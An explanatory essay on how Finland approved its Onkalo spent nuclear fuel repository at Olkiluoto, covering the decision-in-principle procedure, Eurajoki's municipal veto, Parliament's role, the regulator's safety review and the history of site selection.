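# Finland's decision in principle and Eurajoki's veto: political consent to a spent nuclear fuel repository

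## What is Finland burying at Olkiluoto, and who has a say?

Finland intends to bury the spent fuel from its nuclear power plants in the bedrock of Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki on the country's west coast. The repository there, Onkalo ("cave"), is the first of its kind in the world with a licence to operate. The Finnish Government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, about 25 years after the political decision to build the repository. Finnish law required a *decision in principle* before any licence: the Government had to declare that building the facility was in the overall interest of society, and Parliament then had to vote on whether that declaration stayed in force. Eurajoki's elected council could veto the project, and the national safety regulator had to find no obstacle to it. All four had agreed by May 2001, before excavation of Onkalo began.

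### The fuel and the rock

Nuclear fuel is uranium, usually as ceramic pellets stacked inside metal rods. In the reactor the uranium atoms split, which produces heat for making electricity and leaves a mix of far more radioactive elements in the rods. After some years the fuel no longer sustains the reaction well enough, and the operator replaces it. Finland's Nuclear Energy Decree, as translated in the state's legal database Finlex, defines spent nuclear fuel as material that has been used as fuel and "contains significant amounts of nuclear waste".

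The spent fuel will stay dangerous for longer than any human institution has lasted. It will be highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years, according to *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA. Posiva, the company that will bury the fuel, expects its radioactivity to take about 100,000 years to fall to that of the uranium ore it came from. The repository is meant to store the fuel safely for at least that long and perhaps for a million years, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). For comparison, the last ice sheet melted off Finland a little over 10,000 years ago.

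For now the fuel sits in interim stores at the power plants, an arrangement that works only while somebody looks after the stores. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) is the English translation of the law under which Finland approved and licensed the repository (the 1987 Act from here on). Under it, anyone planning permanent disposal must make sure that long-term safety does not depend on people watching the site. However far in the future, the waste must cause no radiation exposure above the level considered acceptable at the time of disposal.

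The design therefore relies on a series of barriers that need no upkeep. In an encapsulation plant on the surface, Posiva will seal the fuel into canisters of cast iron and copper. Vehicles will carry the canisters into tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground, where each will go into its own hole in the rock, packed in bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water. Posiva will then fill the tunnel with more swelling clay and close it with a steel-reinforced concrete plug. The iron gives the canister strength, the copper resists corrosion, and the clay limits the flow of water around it. The rock keeps all of this away from people and weather. In late August 2026 Posiva drilled the first hole meant for a canister with real fuel in it. The hole took about ten hours to drill and is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, in rock 1.9 billion years old, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins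 drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026).

It will still be physically possible to recover the canisters after burial. World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository* reports that when the Government licensed construction in 2015, it required Posiva to submit an analysis of retrievability (the technical possibility of bringing canisters back to the surface) with any later application to operate the facility. But the burial seems practically permanent, because nobody plans to take the canisters out again, and once Posiva has filled and sealed the tunnels, getting them back would be a mining project.

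Finland also has nowhere else to send the fuel. Until 1996 the Loviisa plant, on the south coast, returned its spent fuel to the Soviet Union and later to Russia. Parliament ended this with a 1994 amendment to the 1987 Act that requires waste from Finnish reactors to be handled, stored and disposed of in Finland, with small exceptions such as research samples. The amendment also bars foreign nuclear waste. If one municipality refused to host the repository, Finland would still need one elsewhere in the country, and a municipality that agreed could expect only Finland's waste. The new Nuclear Energy Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not allow direct disposal of other countries' fuel either, as Sari Multala, the Minister of Climate and the Environment, explained in Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026).

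### The actors

Posiva, the applicant, will run the repository. Posiva is owned by two power companies, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), which operates the three reactors on Olkiluoto, and Fortum, which operates the two at Loviisa. Demokraatti reports that Posiva is responsible for carrying out the project safely and its owners for making sure it has the money. Posiva has also joined the National Nuclear Waste Management Fund, the state's system for setting aside the costs of waste management in advance. Once the repository closes, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state.

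STUK, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, is the independent regulator. It sets the detailed safety requirements and inspects the work, and the Government could not grant the operating licence without its positive opinion. STUK says that it and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

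Much of that work goes into reviewing a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a facility will be safe, including long after it closes. The safety case takes the place of a full test, because nobody can run a repository for 100,000 years to see whether it leaks. The applicant describes how the canisters, clay and rock should change over time, and what would happen if one of them performed worse than planned. It then calculates how much radioactive material could reach the surface, and how quickly. The applicant supports these steps with laboratory experiments, site measurements and computer models, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument.

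STUK took more than four years to review Posiva's operating licence application, from May 2022 to August 2026, and finished more than two and a half years later than the ministry had first hoped. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025) explains that part of the delay came from gaps and inconsistencies in Posiva's material and from the company's late technical changes.

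The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment received Posiva's applications and asked STUK for its opinion. The ministry also drafts nuclear waste legislation and supervises compliance with it, according to Fortum's *Nuclear waste management* (2016). The Government, meaning the ministers acting together, makes the decision in principle and later grants the construction and operating licences.

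Eurajoki's council and Parliament each had one binding vote on the repository, both early in the approval process. The council voted in January 2000, when Eurajoki had lived with reactors on Olkiluoto for about two decades. Parliament ratified the decision in principle in May 2001, which meant voting to leave it in force. Neither of the two later licences needed a second approval from the municipality or Parliament, so the formal power to act on anything learned later about the rock or the copper lay with STUK and the Government.

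### Four decades of steps

The process began with a policy decision in 1983, in which the Government set a timetable for choosing a site, starting construction in 2010 and starting disposal in 2020. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, the search started with a screening of the whole country and narrowed to detailed investigations at four sites. *Posiva receives a construction licence for a spent nuclear fuel disposal facility* (Kearney, 2015) reproduces the ministry's press release on the construction licence, which gives the exact dates of the decisions of 2000 and 2001.

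| Date | Who acted | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | Government | Sets the schedule for site selection, construction and disposal |
| 1987 | Parliament | Passes the Nuclear Energy Act, with the municipal veto |
| 1999 | Posiva | Applies for a decision in principle for Olkiluoto |
| January 2000 | Eurajoki's council | Votes in favour |
| 21 December 2000 | Government | Makes the decision in principle |
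| 18 May 2001 | Parliament | Ratifies it |
| 2004 | Posiva | Starts excavating Onkalo |
| 12 November 2015 | Government | Grants the construction licence |
| 30 December 2021 | Posiva | Applies for the operating licence |
| 4 August 2026 | STUK | Finds no safety obstacle to the operating licence |
| 22 October 2026 | Government | Grants the operating licence |

The project got its construction licence about five years later than the 1983 timetable called for, and the first burial will be at least six years late, which are small delays for a plan this old.

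Posiva dug Onkalo under STUK's supervision as an underground research facility to study the rock at depth, and it later became part of the disposal facility. The table omits a second round of consent. In January 2002 the Government extended the approval to fuel from Olkiluoto 3, a reactor that had not yet been built, and Parliament agreed that May, according to a Government release carried by NordenBladet.

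### Where things stand

The operating licence runs to the end of 2070. It lets Posiva dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium (tU, the usual unit for spent fuel), according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). This comes to about 3,300 canisters, each holding roughly two tonnes of uranium. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year once operations are fully under way, and it expects to continue until the 2120s, then backfill and close the repository.

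Even if Posiva buried 60 canisters every year from 2027 through 2070, it would bury only about 2,640 of the 3,300 under one licence. A later government will therefore have to decide whether to license the rest, long after everyone who voted in 2000 and 2001 has left office.

Press reports disagree about which reactors' fuel the licence covers. According to the AFP story that eNCA published, the repository will take fuel from all five Finnish reactors. Multala told reporters that this licence allows only fuel from Olkiluoto 1 and 2 and Loviisa 1 and 2, and that Posiva could, for example, seek an extension when the licence ends if it wanted to add fuel from Olkiluoto 3. She was presenting the Government's decision, so her account is probably more reliable. The AFP story may be describing the long-term plan.

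The licence also covers some less dangerous material. Posiva may handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of low-level and intermediate-level waste from its own facilities and its owners' plants, and may dispose of half of that. It may also dispose of small amounts of radioactive waste from Finnish hospitals and research institutions.

Under other terms, Posiva must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years of the licence. The 1987 Act alone would have allowed up to 15 years between overall assessments of a disposal facility, and STUK had asked for an earlier date. Posiva must also preserve the essential records of what it has buried, so that the State has them when it takes over.

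Posiva has not yet put any spent fuel underground. It may not start until STUK has carried out a commissioning inspection and confirmed that the conditions for safe operation are met. Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Philippe Bordarier, the head of TVO, hoped for a start at the end of the year or, more likely, early in 2027. When Posiva received the licence in October, it declined to give a detailed schedule.

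In the latest step, a rehearsal in November, Posiva and TVO moved a transport cask without fuel about three kilometres to the encapsulation plant and docked it to the cell where machines will handle the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026). The test went well apart from some minor adjustments to the equipment. Posiva still has to carry out a more demanding test with the cask and has not set a date for it, so a first burial before the end of 2026 looks very unlikely.

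The industry association Finnish Energy wrote in *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023) that Finland was the first country to have solved the problem of spent fuel disposal. That claim was premature, because no canister had been buried yet. It would still be premature in 2050, because we would expect even many bad repositories to go a few decades without a leak. The people who could find out whether the safety case was right will live thousands of years from now, and nobody can ask for their consent. The people who did consent had to rely on an argument for the repository's safety, and in 2000 that argument was much less complete than the one STUK accepted in 2026. What makes a practically permanent decision legitimate when people can argue that it is safe but can't observe whether it is?

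## What does the decision-in-principle procedure require?

Under the 1987 Act, elected bodies first decide whether Finland wants a particular nuclear facility at a particular place. Whether the facility is safe enough to build and run is a separate legal and technical question, which the company has to answer in full only later, when it applies for licences. Sections 11 to 15, which take up about two pages, cover the political decision. They apply to large reactors as well as to repositories, so much of the evidence on how they work in practice comes from reactor projects.

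### Why the politics come first

Before 1987, a ministry granted every licence under the Atomic Energy Act of 1957. That law did not cover facilities that handle only nuclear waste, so a repository would have fallen outside it. The Finnish Government's bill for the 1987 Act, *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja eräiksi siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (1985), describes these rules and reports that people in the public debate wanted a more democratic procedure for the biggest nuclear decisions, with more attention to municipalities and citizens and above all a stronger role for Parliament. The bill was before Parliament by April 1985, a year before the Chernobyl accident, and already contained the municipal veto.

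The Government argued that a large nuclear project affects energy policy, regional policy, employment, competitiveness, and foreign and trade relations, and that someone should weigh all of these together. The bill therefore introduced a concept new to Finnish legislation, the overall interest of society ("overall good" in some English translations). The drafters chose it to make clear that the decision is a judgement about what is expedient, which the decision-maker can consider as broadly as possible.

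They kept safety out of that weighing. They conceded that the overall interest of society could be said to presuppose safety, but they wanted it to be a separate requirement, settled as a question of law. If safety were just one factor among several, a government could accept a somewhat less safe facility because the country badly needed the electricity or the region needed the jobs.

The drafters also wanted the Government to take up a project as early as possible, which they thought would benefit both society and the applicant. The bill's general reasons don't explain why, but presumably ministers would feel pressure to say yes if the company had already ordered the machinery, and the company would rather hear a no before it has spent the money. Until Parliament has voted, the Act bars the applicant from taking steps so economically significant that they might limit Parliament's or the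 Government's freedom to decide. The decree in Finlex lists these steps: signing a binding contract for the facility or its essential parts, manufacturing those parts, and excavating considerable underground spaces. It exempts steps that would cause only minor losses if the project fell through.

The drawback of deciding early is that politicians decide when they know least about the facility. Deciding then is reasonable only if the later stages can still stop the project.

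Giving Parliament a vote also required a constitutional enactment. *Lausunto n:o 17* (1985), from the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, explained that an ordinary law could not give Parliament a task that the constitution did not mention. The opening clause of the Finnish Parliament's *Kärnenergilag* (1987), the Swedish-language text of the Act, cites the procedure for constitutional enactments. Parliament normally had to approve such a bill twice, with an election in between and a two-thirds majority the second time, unless five sixths of the members voting declared the matter urgent. The dates suggest that Parliament voted on this bill both before and after an election. The Grand Committee's report, *Suuren valiokunnan mietintö n:o 90* (1986), backed the bill in June 1986, Finland held an election in March 1987, and the Act is dated 11 December 1987.

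### From application to vote

The Act and its decree together lay down these steps:

1. The company carries out an environmental impact assessment (EIA), because it must attach the report to its application.
2. It applies to the Government, naming the location, purpose and scale of the facility. It attaches outlines of the technology, the safety principles and the waste management plans, with evidence of its expertise and finances.
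3. The ministry asks STUK for a preliminary safety assessment. It also asks for statements from the Ministry of the Environment, the host municipality's council, the neighbouring municipalities and several other authorities.
4. The company writes an overview of the facility, its expected environmental effects and its safety. Once the ministry has checked the text, the company sends it to every household in the host municipality and to other households close by.
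5. At least a month after the overview becomes available, the ministry holds a public hearing in the host municipality. It also collects written opinions, and passes everything on to the Government.
6. The Government checks whether two preconditions hold and, if they do, considers the overall interest of society.
7. If the Government decides in favour, it sends the decision to Parliament, which either annuls it or leaves it in force.

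The hearing on Posiva's application took place in Eurajoki on 9 November 1999, according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000). Posiva did more than was required by also sending the overview to every household in the neighbouring municipalities.

The right to submit written opinions was narrower in 2000 than it is now. An older English version of the Act, from the Ministry of Trade and Industry, then responsible for nuclear energy, includes amendments only up to 2008 and is closer to the text that applied then. It required the ministry to invite written opinions only from nearby residents, nearby municipalities and local authorities. A 2017 amendment extended the invitation to the general public. Neither version makes the opinions binding, and the ministry only has to make sure that the Government receives them before it decides.

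Finnish law on EIAs calls for an early start because the company can still choose between alternatives, so the assessment is more likely to change the project. Penttinen (2025), in the legal survey *Nuclear Energy in Finland*, reports that some Finnish commentators object to requiring an EIA this early, because the company is still planning the project and there is less to assess. An early assessment is therefore vaguer, and in Posiva's case the Government dealt with this by requiring updated environmental reports at the construction licence stage.

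Sections 11 to 15 of the Act also do not require the host municipality's council to wait for STUK's assessment before it votes. A careful council would wait, but the Act leaves the timing to the council and the ministry.

### Two preconditions and a judgement

Section 14 is the core of the procedure. Before making a decision in principle, the Government must ascertain that the host municipality is in favour of the facility and that no facts have arisen indicating that the facility could not be built safely, meaning without harm to people, the environment or property. The Government may weigh the benefits and drawbacks for society only if both preconditions hold. It must then pay particular attention to the country's energy supply, the suitability and environmental effects of the site, and the arrangements for fuel and waste.

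The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee described the two preconditions as conditions of legality. It considered it indisputable that the decision sent to Parliament, or the attached reasons, must contain the facts needed to show that both are met. A government that went ahead without the host municipality's support would therefore break the law, however good its other reasons.

The safety precondition is a weak test because it is worded negatively. The company passes unless somebody has found a reason to think that the facility can't be safe, and doesn't have to show that it will be. On its own, this test could let a little-studied site pass more easily than a well-studied site with one known problem. But STUK has to examine the plans and include a statement from the advisory committee on nuclear safety, so somebody competent has at least looked for problems. To get the licences,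 the company also has to prove reliably that it meets the safety requirements.

Section 14 gives STUK no formal veto, because the Government decides whether such facts have arisen and may use evidence from anyone. In 2000 it relied on STUK's assessment together with the EIA report and the other statements. But a government could hardly find that no such facts had arisen if its own regulator had just reported some, so in practice an adverse assessment would almost certainly stop a project.

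In logical terms, approval is a conjunction. Write M for the host municipality being in favour, S for the absence of a known safety obstacle, G for the Government's judgement that the facility is in the overall interest of society, and P for Parliament's vote to leave the decision in force. The project passes this stage only if

M ∧ S ∧ G ∧ P

is true. Three yeses can't outvote a no, and strong support from one body can't make up for reluctance in another.

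| Who | What a no does | What a yes does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host municipality's council | Bars the Government from deciding in favour | Meets one of the two preconditions |
| STUK | In practice, stops the Government from finding the safety precondition met | Supports a finding that it is met |
| Government | Ends the application | Sends the decision to Parliament |
| Parliament | Annuls the decision | Lets the company prepare and apply for a construction licence |
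| Neighbouring municipalities, other authorities, the public | Gives the Government something to consider | The same |

No one listed in the table can get a project approved alone. Parliament can't approve a project that the Government has rejected, because the Government sends it only favourable decisions. In 2010 the Government rejected Fortum's application for a third reactor at Loviisa, along with Posiva's application to enlarge the repository for that reactor's fuel. That summer, Parliament voted only on the three applications the Government had approved.

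A project must meet all four conditions, so if each had an independent 90% chance of being met, it would pass only about 66% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, and the company has a lot of influence over them because it chooses where and when to apply and can find out what a council thinks before filing. We should therefore expect a veto to have most of its effect before the formal procedure begins, as companies avoid places that would refuse.

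### The municipal veto

The elected council decides by ordinary vote whether to use the veto, since the Act doesn't require a referendum or a special majority. In Pyhäjoki, on the west coast, the council voted 16 to 5 to support a reactor proposed by the company Fennovoima, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish municipality favours Fennovoima plant*. A municipality may hold an advisory referendum, but the result would not replace the council's statement.

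The council doesn't have to give reasons for refusing, and the Act sets no test that a refusal must pass. The council can refuse because it distrusts the safety case, fears for the municipality's reputation or dislikes the company. Section 14 requires a statement in favour, so silence doesn't count as consent, and a council that replied that it had no opinion would block the project. The summary of the 1985 bill put the rule negatively, barring a decision in principle if the host municipality took a negative view.

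No other body can override a refusal. The Finnish Government called the host municipality's favourable statement an absolute condition in its 1985 bill, and explained that it wanted to emphasise municipal self-government. Penttinen describes the rule in the same terms. The Act makes no exception for an urgent national need, even though another part of it requires Finland to dispose of its own waste. The remaining way round a refusal would be for Parliament to change the law, which is a slower and more visible thing to do than overruling one council. (Parliament has in fact now rewritten the procedure, in the 2026 Act.)

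The scope of court review depends on which decision is challenged. Section 75 bars appeals against the decision in principle. Penttinen connects this with the nature of the decision, which rests more on policy discretion than on legal assessment. She adds that Parliament's vote can't be appealed either.

Residents of a Finnish municipality can, however, generally challenge a council decision, such as Eurajoki's statement, in an administrative court, which reviews only whether the decision was lawful. Eurajoki's statement became legally valid only on 17 November 2000, about ten months after the vote and five weeks before the Government acted. The length of the delay suggests an appeal. A court could have struck down the council's approval, for instance because the council had broken its own rules of procedure, but it could not have changed a refusal into an approval.

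A decision in principle is lawful only if the two preconditions are met, but no court hears appeals on whether the Government was right to find that they were. Checking that finding is mainly up to Parliament, which is presumably why the Constitutional Law Committee insisted on seeing the facts. Courts have a larger role at the next stage, because registered environmental and residents' associations have had an explicit right to appeal against construction licences since 2004.

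Neighbouring municipalities can make a statement, but section 14 attaches no consequence to it. The principle of self-government partly explains why only the host municipality has a veto, because it gives a municipality authority over its own land and not over its neighbours' land. There is also a practical reason, since the ministry announced Posiva's project in six municipalities besides Eurajoki, and seven councils would have had to agree if all of them had held a veto. But the distinction is somewhat arbitrary in terms of risk, because groundwater can flow across municipal borders and a family just outside the host municipality may live closer to the facility than most of the host's residents.

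The host municipality has one veto, over the decision in principle. Under the decree, the ministry must ask the municipality for an opinion on a construction licence only if the facility did not need a decision in principle, so it does not have to ask about repositories or large reactors. The municipality gets another veto only if the company needs a new decision in principle, for instance to enlarge the repository beyond what the earlier decision covers.

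The council still has one indirect influence on the project. The Government may grant a construction licence only if a local detailed plan reserves a site for the facility, and Finnish municipalities draw up these plans. A council that had changed its mind might therefore use planning to hinder the project. In Eurajoki this influence was weak, since the Government had already found in 2000 that land use planning was no obstacle at Olkiluoto.

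The veto could have come later in the process, as it does for uranium mines. Since 2011 the Act, as translated by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, has required the municipality's support for a uranium mine's licence itself. A mining municipality therefore has a full licence application to review when it decides, while a repository's host municipality has only outlines.

### Parliament's vote

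Under section 15, Parliament may annul the Government's decision "as such" or decide that it remains in force "as such". Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee took this to mean that Parliament can't attach conditions to its approval. A specialised committee has to examine the decision before the full chamber votes. Its report may include demands that resemble conditions, but these have only political weight. Parliament can't approve a project by not voting, because a construction licence can be granted only if Parliament has decided that the decision in principle remains in force.

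The Government has more discretion than Parliament. According to a Finnish Parliament committee report, in the early 1990s the Government found that a new reactor at either Olkiluoto or Loviisa would be in the overall interest of society, but rejected the part of the application that concerned disposal of the reactor's decommissioning waste. The Government could thus approve part of an application and let the company choose between two sites. Parliament could only accept or reject the resulting decision as it stood, and annulled it in 1993. Parliament has been more favourable since then. Penttinen counts four approved decisions in principle for additional nuclear power against that one rejection.

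Members who would accept a smaller project, or the same project on stricter terms, have no way to vote for either. Parliament could instead have decided on each facility by passing a statute. The Constitutional Law Committee noted that Parliament could then have set limiting conditions itself through ordinary legislation. A single member could also have started the process with a private bill.

The argument for all-or-nothing voting is that amendments could undo the earlier consents. If Parliament could double the amount of waste or move the site, it might approve a project that the host municipality had never supported and STUK had never assessed. This argument doesn't explain why Parliament can't make a project smaller or its terms stricter, since those who had already agreed would seldom object to such changes. The committee regarded the vote as more than a formality. It wrote that Parliament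 judges the decision mainly on social grounds, whereas when reviewing government decrees it usually checks only that they stay within certain limits.

### What a decision in principle does not give

A company with a ratified decision in principle still needs a construction licence before it can start building the facility. According to the Finnish Government's 1985 bill, Parliament's vote means in substance only that the company may continue its preparations and that one of the conditions for that licence is met. The other conditions cover the safety of the plans, the site, security, waste management, expertise and finances. After construction, the company needs an operating licence, which requires the facility itself to meet the safety requirements.

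"Preparations" can be substantial, however. The ban on large excavations ends once Parliament has voted, and the decision of December 2000 expressly allowed the project to proceed to underground research facilities. Posiva could therefore dig to the repository's planned depth long before it had a construction licence.

Posiva carries the financial risk of this work. The decision of December 2000 gives it no right to compensation if the Government refuses a construction licence. Once construction is under way, section 27 of the Act entitles the company to reasonable compensation for its direct construction costs if the Government cancels a licence or refuses to let the facility operate, unless the reason is safety or the company's own breach of the rules. A change of policy at that stage could therefore cost the State a great deal, but a refusal on safety grounds would not require compensation.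 This protects the later safety reviews from one kind of financial pressure, though not from the awkwardness of refusing a facility that already exists.

The Government can still change its mind on policy, because the drafters left room for politics in licensing, although they kept political benefits from outweighing safety. Both later licences must also be in line with the overall interest of society, and the Government told Posiva in its decision of December 2000 that it would consider this again.

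Finally, a decision in principle can expire. Sections 11 to 15 set no time limit, but the Government can put one in the decision, and Posiva had 15 years from Parliament's vote to apply for a construction licence. The Government has enforced such a deadline. TVO received a decision in principle for a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto in 2010 and had until June 2015 to apply. Its third reactor was running years late, so in 2014 it asked for five more years. The Government refused, as Penttinen recounts, and TVO dropped the project for the time being. To build the reactor, it would need a new decision in principle.

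## Why did the search for a site end at Olkiluoto?

In May 1999 Posiva applied for approval at a single site, Olkiluoto. The search had begun 16 years earlier with maps of the whole country. Geologists did most of the early narrowing, but they were better at ruling places out than at ranking the rest. From about 1986 the companies also considered which municipalities were likely to agree.

### A deadline for a suitable site

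A Government decision of 10 November 1983 set the timetable. It was also called a "decision in principle", but it laid out a programme for nuclear waste and did not approve any facility. At the time the Government hoped to send the fuel abroad permanently, according to Hokkanen's *EIA and Decision Making in Search of Each other* (2001). The power companies had to prepare for disposal in Finland in case that didn't work out. They could not plan to store the fuel indefinitely, because the decision excluded storage as a long-term method, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stakeholder Involvement and Confidence in the Process of Decision-making for the Disposal* (2002), the record of a workshop in Turku.

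According to *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility* (Ruokola, 2000), the companies had to report on their progress in 1985 and 1992 and be ready to select a site by the end of 2000, before construction and disposal. The document contains STUK's appraisal of the project.

*Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (Palonen, 2016) quotes the milestone for 2000 as "a suitable disposal site has been chosen and studied". Palonen, who worked for Posiva, adds that nobody required the company to find the best location in Finland. Posiva could therefore stop once it had found a suitable site, without having to study all the serious alternatives first. The Government made its decision on Olkiluoto ten days before the deadline.

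### From 327 areas to five

TVO ran the search at first. Finnish bedrock consists of fairly intact blocks separated by fracture zones, bands where the rock is heavily cracked. TVO wanted to avoid these zones because water moves faster through them, future earth movements would probably follow them, and people might one day drill there for water or ore. TVO used satellite images, aerial photographs and geophysical maps to find lineaments, long linear features in the landscape, and assumed that every lineament was a fracture zone. This left 327 blocks, most of them 100 square kilometres or more.

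The figures below come mainly from Hartley, Roberts and colleagues' *The early stages of implementing geological disposal* (2017), a review for England's Environment Agency.

| Stage | Areas left | What decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large blocks between fracture zones | 327 | Lineaments on maps and images |
| Environmental screening | 162 | Population, roads, protected land, groundwater resources |
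| Geological scoring | 61 | Block size, fracture density, topography, visible bedrock |
| Smaller areas inside the 61 blocks | 134 | Subdivision along smaller fracture zones |
| Second geological review, 1985 | 101 | Steep topography, blocks too small |
| Olkiluoto added | 102 | A separate survey of the island |
| Official advice, 1986 | 85 | Unpublished plans for conservation areas |
| Preliminary investigations, 1987–1992 | 5 | Local support, land ownership, variety of rock |
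| Detailed investigations, 1993–2000 | 4 | Three of the five, with Loviisa added in 1997 |
| Posiva's application, 1999 | 1 | Acceptance, infrastructure, transport |

The search was systematic but relied on what geologists could see from the surface. They measured about 13,000 fractures along 15 kilometres of exposed rock. Groundwater data existed only for the top 200 metres, less than half the depth of today's repository. Areas with more visible bedrock scored higher because geologists could be surer about them, so a good block under thick soil could score lower than a mediocre exposed one. The geologists scored the smaller areas by giving each attribute 1 to 5 points and adding the points without weights. Nobody tested whether different weights would have changed the result.

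A method like this can remove clearly bad areas, but it can't identify the best one. TVO seems to have understood this, since it considered the differences between the 101 remaining areas marginal and thought it could not fairly separate them without more fieldwork.

Olkiluoto was not one of the 101 areas because the mapping method worked poorly on the coast, where the sea hid one side of each block. TVO therefore surveyed the island separately and found a large enough block of potentially suitable rock. That reason for a separate survey is sound, but it would apply to the rest of the coast too, and Hartley and colleagues mention a special survey only for Olkiluoto. TVO presumably chose to survey Olkiluoto because it already had two reactors there.

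Local consent began to matter when TVO narrowed 85 areas to five, before it had drilled a deep hole at any of the sites. Municipalities would soon have a veto, so TVO saw no sense in studying a site in a community that opposed it from the outset. Where possible, it also considered only sites with a single landowner. It met interested municipalities to discuss long-term safety and what a host could gain, and several of them invited it to start work.

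Geology still had some influence on the shortlist. STUK reviewed the programme in 1986 and wanted TVO to study different kinds of rock, partly because rocks differ in how well they bind radioactive substances. TVO chose Romuvaara (gneiss), Veitsivaara (granite and gneiss), Syyry (tonalite), Kivetty (granodiorite) and Olkiluoto (a mixture of gneiss, granite and tonalite). Some reviewers objected that all these rocks were rich in silica. In 1990 the ministry asked TVO to also study darker, silica-poor rock. The resulting studies, from 1993 and 1996, found that such rock had no advantage and one drawback, since it often contains ore and might attract future miners.

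TVO concluded in its 1992 safety analysis that all five sites probably had suitable bedrock. The company continued studying Olkiluoto, Romuvaara and Kivetty but dropped Veitsivaara and Syyry, although neither had failed on safety.

### The export ban and Posiva

Until the mid-1990s TVO was looking for a site only for its own spent fuel. Imatran Voima, the owner of the Loviisa plant and now part of Fortum, did not need a Finnish repository as long as it could return its spent fuel to Russia. The 1994 export ban meant that it needed one too, but TVO had already been researching sites for more than a decade.

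TVO and Imatran Voima founded Posiva in 1995, with TVO owning 60% and Imatran Voima 40%, and Posiva took over the search the following year. By sharing a repository, the companies avoided having to build a second encapsulation plant and set of tunnels and persuade a second municipality. Posiva had to plan for the fuel from the companies' four reactors, about 2,500 tonnes over 40 years of operation.

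The merger also gave Posiva another candidate municipality that was used to nuclear power. In 1997 Posiva added Hästholmen, the island where the Loviisa plant stands. Hästholmen had not been through the preliminary investigations, and Posiva had only about two years to study it before applying for Olkiluoto, whereas investigators had been working at the other three sites since 1987.

### Four municipalities and one assessment

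Posiva compared the four sites publicly in an environmental impact assessment that ran from 1997 to 1999. Parliament had passed Finland's law on such assessments only in 1994, so few residents had seen the procedure before. As the developer, Posiva ran the assessment and opened an office in each municipality. The Ministry of Trade and Industry supervised it, whereas regional environment centres supervised most other projects' assessments.

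In autumn 1997 Posiva held four meetings in each municipality, two open to everyone and two for local associations, to learn which effects people wanted it to study. It submitted a programme for the assessment in February 1998. The ministry displayed the programme in the four municipalities and their 27 neighbours, and took comments for two months. It approved the programme as a good basis, but asked Posiva to look further at alternatives within final disposal, at radiation in every phase of the project and at the effect on the municipalities' image. Posiva finished the report in May 1999. The public could comment on it from 21 June to 20 August, and the ministry accepted it in November.

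Few people took part in the assessment. Hokkanen, a political scientist, counted 192 participants at the four opening meetings and 101 at the official hearings in spring 1998, out of about 32,400 residents over 15. In Kuhmo the number fell from 70 to 14. Each municipality had also appointed a contact official for the assessment, at Posiva's suggestion. The four officials received 12 contacts in total during the 1998 comment period, only four of them from private individuals.

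More people wrote to the ministry, which received 125 written comments on the programme, 104 of them from individual citizens. Almost all were critical. Their objections included the lack of alternatives to burial, the risks of transport and the damage to their municipality's reputation. Of the comments, 61 came from Kuhmo and its surroundings and only 8 from Eurajoki.

A year later the report itself attracted just 15 comments, and this time Eurajoki was the most active of the four municipalities. Posiva had applied for a decision in principle in the same month as the report, naming Eurajoki as the only site, and had just made a financial agreement with the municipality. People in Kuhmo, Loviisa and Äänekoski had little reason to comment on a comparison when they already knew the result.

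The meetings and letters are poor evidence of what most residents thought, because the people at the meetings were mainly active members of local associations and the letter-writers were mainly opponents. Opinion surveys are better evidence. A representative survey for the EIA found that majorities in Eurajoki and Loviisa would accept the repository in their own municipality, but not in Kuhmo or Äänekoski, where acceptance was "markedly lower" according to Nuclear Engineering International. In Eurajoki, 59% of residents were in favour in 1999, and the rest were opposed or undecided.

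Interviews and questionnaires also showed fewer worries and fears in Eurajoki and Loviisa. The usual explanation is familiarity, since residents there had lived beside reactors for about 20 years without a serious accident. Some of the difference may arise because a nuclear plant brings in people who work at it and probably puts off people who dislike nuclear power.

In Äänekoski, a local protest group called the Kivetty movement had also helped to elect a council more sceptical of the project than the previous one, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. A veto there was therefore a real possibility. Kimmo Tuikka, of the movement, told the workshop in Turku that the town had long had a bad image and did not want another reason for one.

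### What separated the sites

| | Eurajoki | Loviisa | Kuhmo | Äänekoski |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Olkiluoto | Hästholmen | Romuvaara | Kivetty |
| Nuclear plant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority for the repository | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People at the first EIA meeting | 46 | 58 | 70 | 18 |
| People at the 1998 hearing | 32 | 44 | 14 | 11 |
| Groundwater at disposal depth | Saline | Saline | Fresh | Fresh |
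| Fuel to bring in | From Loviisa | From Olkiluoto | All of it | All of it |
| Net gain to the municipality, million marks a year | 7–9 | 7–9 | 1–2 at most | 7–9 |

The financial gain would have been smallest in Kuhmo because Finland evened out tax revenue between municipalities, and the State reduced Kuhmo's subsidies when businesses there brought in more tax. Kuhmo would have kept at most about €340,000 a year, against €1.2 million to €1.5 million elsewhere, even though Posiva expected the effect on employment to be greatest there. A poorer municipality therefore had less financial reason to volunteer than a richer one.

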